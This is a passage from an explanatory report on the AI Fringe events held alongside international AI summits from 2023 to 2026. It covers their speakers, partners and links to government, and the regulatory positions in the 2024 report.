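The Fringe's claim of independence is weakest when it comes to its speakers. Besides Donelan, they included Chloe Smith, a Conservative MP, who closed the second day in conversation with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. Smith was technology secretary from April to July 2023, while Donelan was on maternity leave, and held the post when Sunak announced the Summit. She spoke again on the Thursday, and that afternoon Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former digital minister, joined a panel on democratic institutions. The best-known opposition politician on the programme was probably Labour's Harriet Harman, who spoke about how AI could widen social gaps.

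State regulators also took part. On 2 November DRCF's chief executive, Kate Jones, introduced a panel of senior officials, one each from the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. DRCF reported the next day that they had discussed their joint work on AI and a planned AI and Digital Hub. These regulators make their decisions at arm's length from ministers, and people affected by AI have good reason to want to hear from them. But the announced panel included no critics or company representatives, so any challenge had to come from the audience.

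Government, industry and the AI Fringe came closest together at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters on 31 October, the evening before the Summit. Donelan and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave speeches. Neff, who went there from the British Library, calls it "the afterparty" but does not say who organised it. It may have been an AI Fringe event, a Google event to which AI Fringe speakers were invited, or a welcome for Summit delegates. Whoever organised it, a minister spoke at the headquarters of a company that was an AI Fringe partner and took part in the Summit, which was supposed to scrutinise its models.

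The AI Fringe was independent in the sense that the government did not run it, but it was never at a distance from the government, and its organisers did not want it to be. An event about public policy benefits from having ministers and regulators there. The People's Panel, for example, could question a DSIT official because one attended.

### Whether anything reached Bletchley

People who attended both the AI Fringe and the Summit could have carried ideas from one to the other. At the Google DeepMind reception, Neff talked to Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who were both on their way to Bletchley. Neff was pleased that they would be there to argue for looking at AI's social effects alongside the technology. However, both were already well known for that view, so they did not get it from the AI Fringe.

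Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former member of the European Parliament, provides the nearest thing to a direct link. At the Summit at Bletchley on 1 November, she highlighted calls to give randomly selected citizens a place in bodies that advise on AI, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). The People's Panel later recommended something similar. But when Schaake made these remarks, the panel had not yet written its recommendations and she did not speak at the AI Fringe until the next day, so the idea must have reached her some other way.

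The timing made the AI Fringe unlikely to influence governments in any case. Governments published the Bletchley Declaration, their joint statement on AI risks, on 1 November, the Fringe's third day. The People's Panel presented its recommendations on 3 November, after the delegates had left.

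## The 2024 report and the later AI Fringe events

The organisers published *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* on 26 February 2024, nearly four months after the event. NISO's *Newly Released White Paper from Responsible AI UK* (2024), a notice from an American standards body for publishers and libraries, reproduces an announcement that Responsible AI UK posted that day. On 27 February, Connected by Data told subscribers that the report had come out "yesterday".

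The foreword links the report to the government's response to the consultation on its AI white paper, a 2023 plan for existing regulators to oversee AI, each in its own field. The government issued the response on 6 February, so the organisers probably wrote the foreword about three weeks before they released it. They were encouraged that the response covered issues raised at the AI Fringe, such as bias, privacy and skills. They did not claim credit for this, which would have been hard to justify because the consultation had closed the previous June.

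### Four chapters and no joint position

Four of the five organisations on the editorial team each took charge of a chapter. Responsible AI UK compiled the academic chapter with the Alan Turing Institute, drawing on talks at the AI Fringe, its own roundtables, interviews and written contributions. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the chapter of views from six civil society organisations, Faculty edited the industry chapter, and Connected by Data edited the People's Panel chapter. The fifth organisation, Milltown, may have written the unsigned foreword and afterword, or put the whole document together.

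Each of the three sector chapters in the AI Fringe report carries a note that it combines many discussions and does not represent any particular organisation. According to the foreword, each chapter summarises a consensus within one group, "rather than across groups", though views also differ within sectors. A note above the list of partners adds that the report does not represent any partner's views, and that only the partners listed in each section contributed.

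That last statement does not fit the chapters very well. The civil society chapter names its six contributors, but two of them, Connected by Data and Promising Trouble, were not on the partner list. The industry chapter names its editor but no contributors. It cites the proposals on visas for skilled workers in Startup Coalition's *UK's AI Startup Roadmap*, but readers cannot tell whether Startup Coalition, Google DeepMind or Barclays helped write the chapter. Names would have been most useful here, because companies were advising the government on rules that would bind them.

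### What each group wanted from regulation

The civil society partners wanted Parliament to pass "comprehensive primary legislation". The Act would let regulators obtain information about AI systems and enforce their own decisions, and would place legal duties on anyone who develops, deploys or uses the systems. The partners suggested transport and medical devices as models, where makers have to present evidence that a product is safe.

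They also wanted a wider remit for the AI Safety Institute, the government's new body for testing advanced models. They argued that many risks appear only when people use a system in a particular place, such as a hospital, so laboratory tests will miss them. A focus on frontier AI would also leave out more ordinary systems. The government had just begun using AI to advise the public on pensions and tax.

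The industry partners asked for regulation that was "context-specific, risk-based, outcomes-focused" and that the government would develop in close partnership with business. They approved of the white paper's sector-by-sector approach, but suggested a unit to decide when a use of AI that cuts across sectors needs its own rules. They argued that companies trade more confidently when they know the rules, and that regulators should take the lead so that firms don't have to guess. They also supported a right to redress for people affected by AI decisions. They took no position on a new Act of Parliament.

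Both groups wanted regulators to have more resources and more authority, and the authority might well require legislation. They differed more over who should shape the rules than over whether to legislate. The industry partners wanted business closely involved, while the civil society partners wanted places for the public and for people whom algorithms had already harmed.

The academics made narrower proposals, including a law on police use of AI with its own oversight body. The People's Panel's views were closer to those of civil society. Its members wanted laws "with teeth" and asked why Britain was not making binding rules as the European Union was. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one asked. Connected by Data edited the panel's chapter and contributed to the civil society chapter, which may have made the two slightly more alike.

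Separate chapters allowed the report to include the call for legislation. In a joint statement, Faculty and the Ada Lovelace Institute would have had to agree on every sentence, and the call would probably have been vaguer. But separate chapters also meant that contributors did not have to respond to one another. The organisers hoped to show policymakers where "gaps or differences remain", but they did not set the positions side by side, so readers have to find the gaps themselves. Readers also cannot see who lost an argument within a sector. A bank, a start-up lobby and a developer of frontier models have different interests in AI rules, but the report groups them all as "industry", which it describes at one point as "unanimously" stressing the importance of skills.

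In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its partners announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", according to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*. The money was for studying the risks of AI once it is part of larger systems and infrastructure, which is close to what the civil society partners had wanted. The government later moved away from their position. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and stressed chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, as Plexal's *AI Action Summit and AI Fringe* (2025) reported. There is no evidence that the AI Fringe report influenced either decision.

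### From five days to half a day

The organisers called the 2023 event "this first Fringe" in the foreword, so they evidently intended to hold more. They have held one alongside each international summit since the one at Bletchley Park.

| Date | Summit | AI Fringe | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October to 3 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Five days at the British Library, with events elsewhere | Open to the public |
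| 5 June 2024 | Seoul, 21–22 May | Half a day at the British Library | By registration |
| 11–12 February 2025 | Paris | Two days in London, and sessions in Paris on the 11th | By registration in London, by invitation in Paris |
| 2026, exact date unclear | New Delhi, 16–20 February | An evening in London | By registration, with the address withheld until then |

The 2024 event consisted mainly of two panels and a closing address about the next summit, in France. *AI Fringe 2024* (Smith, 2024), a notice for AIhub, linked to recordings of all three. The first panel reviewed progress on AI safety and the second discussed the obstacles to trustworthy AI. The Seoul summit was smaller than Bletchley and partly online, which may be why Milltown planned so much less. Britain was also in a general election campaign, when ministers make few public appearances.

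The speakers came from Britain, South Korea and France. The Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) lists the second panel as Gina Neff, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, Polly Curtis of the think tank Demos and Resham Kotecha of the Open Data Institute (ODI). None of the four represented a technology company, and a *Wired* editor moderated. Neff had broadly supported the Bletchley summit but now criticised it for leaving out civil society and the concerns of the global south. She also warned against giving too much power to a handful of American companies.

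Kotecha made a similar complaint about Bletchley, saying that the government had not included enough voices and that outside organisations still had to bring people together themselves. She praised the AI Fringe for doing that, then described the effort such work takes. According to the Open Data Institute's account of her remarks, the institute had responded to a consultation every three weeks, on average, for ten months in the previous year. Its staff were also briefing parliamentarians on the white paper and a data protection bill, in competition with technology companies that had "much bigger teams".

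Kotecha wanted Britain to copy a $200 million American fund for AI that serves the public good, so that smaller organisations could also argue for changes in the law. The ODI would presumably be a candidate for such money, but her figures still give some support to the remark about "good will" in the AI Fringe report, which gave no figures of its own. They also suggest that charities would find a half-day event easier to join than a five-day one, though there is no sign that Milltown shortened the event for their sake.

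That effort can quickly go to waste, as it did with the data protection bill, which had fallen by the time Kotecha spoke. In the AI Fringe report, the civil society partners had called the bill the government's only near-term means of preventing harm from AI, while objecting that it would loosen controls on the use of data.

### Official status in Paris

The AI Fringe grew again in February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit, and for the first time it held sessions in the summit's host city. Its partners advertised these as part of "an officially accredited side event". France had published a charter for the summit that set the criteria for official recognition. In 2023, by contrast, the organisers had made a point of being separate from the government's meeting. As far as anyone has reported, accreditation did not give French officials a say over the speakers.

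It also had new partners. In its invitation, Clifford Chance said it was supporting the event alongside 25 other companies and civil society organisations, which would make 26 in all. *Public Voice in AI Development and Governance @ The Fringe Paris Hub* (Davies, 2025) gives the total as 25. Either figure is close to the 24 partners of 2023, but the membership had changed. Clifford Chance named Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, neither of which was a partner in 2023. Google DeepMind was still involved, so at least two developers of frontier models now supported the AI Fringe. The invitation also named the ODI and Colorintech, two civil society partners that had stayed. Clifford Chance did not say whether "support" meant money.

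On the morning of 11 February, the law firm held its own panel on how to make AI trustworthy "in challenging times". The announced speakers were an official from CNIL, the French data protection regulator, an executive from the Japanese investor SoftBank and the co-founder of LightOn, a French AI company. Sabina Ciofu of techUK also joined the panel. None of the known speakers came from civil society. CNIL's *AI Action Summit in Paris* lists the discussion among the regulator's engagements that week.

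That afternoon Connected by Data and its partners ran an hour-long session of short talks and discussion on how industry, universities and government could involve the public in decisions about AI. The session was invitation-only, and anyone who wanted a place had to email Davies. Members of the public had a better chance of attending the AI Fringe in London that week. Fifteen months earlier, Connected by Data had helped to coordinate the letter that criticised Bletchley as a "closed door event". Comparing the two events is a little unfair, because governments were negotiating at Bletchley, while an hour's workshop for specialists decides nothing.

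### More about using AI

The London programme ran for two days at the British Library, and partners again planned their own sessions. The British Academy held a panel on what the humanities, arts and social sciences can contribute to AI in the public interest, with speakers from two universities and two companies. Responsible AI UK's *AI Fringe 2025* (2025) announced a session on projects in Asia, Latin America and Africa, regions that Neff thought the Bletchley summit had neglected.

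Other sessions were more closely related to the government's economic plans. techUK hosted a panel called "The Industrialisation of AI", about spreading the technology through the economy, and another on AI in public services. Startup Coalition, a lobby group for start-ups, led a roundtable on the National Data Library, a government scheme to open up public data. The industry partners had made a similar proposal a year earlier in the 2024 report, which urged the government to offer British companies and universities high-quality datasets for training AI and mentioned the health service's records as an underused asset.

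Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, gave the closing remarks. According to techUK, she promoted the new Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to increase computing power twentyfold by 2030, and announced a council to work with energy companies. The AI Fringe had kept its access to ministers through a change of government, though Clark was more junior than Donelan, who had spoken in 2023 as secretary of state.

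Like the summits, the programme had shifted its focus from safety to the opportunities of AI. The Bletchley summit was about safety, and the AI Fringe spent a day in 2023 discussing what the word should mean. The Paris summit emphasised opportunities, and the London panels did the same. Some attendees resisted the change. Darren Lewis of Plexal, an innovation company that works with the government on AI security, joined the roundtable and left thinking that safety and ethics "still need to be championed" while the United States pushed for speed.

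### An evening in 2026

The fourth summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to techUK's *AI Impact Summit* (2026). The AI Fringe and techUK followed it with a panel discussion and drinks in London. Speakers from civil society, industry, universities and the UK government who had been in India were to report on what had happened there and what Britain should do next.

The invitation was written for people who already worked in the field, a narrower audience than the "AI for everyone" of 2023. It offered a chance to "connect with fellow leaders shaping the future of AI policy and practice", though nothing in it excluded the public. Guests learned the address only after registering, but many organisers do this for security or because space is limited.

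The clearest statement of who runs the AI Fringe is in a data notice on the same page, which says that guests' details will go to techUK and to "AI Fringe (organised by Milltown Partners)". The 2024 report had listed Milltown as one of 24 partners, but by 2025 Lewis was already using the phrase "Milltown Partners' AI Fringe event". The notice's wording suggests that the AI Fringe is a name Milltown uses for its events and not a separate legal entity, though a short note is weak evidence for that.

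As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of another AI Fringe event that year. Each one so far has accompanied an international summit, so a gap between summits does not mean that Milltown has stopped organising them.
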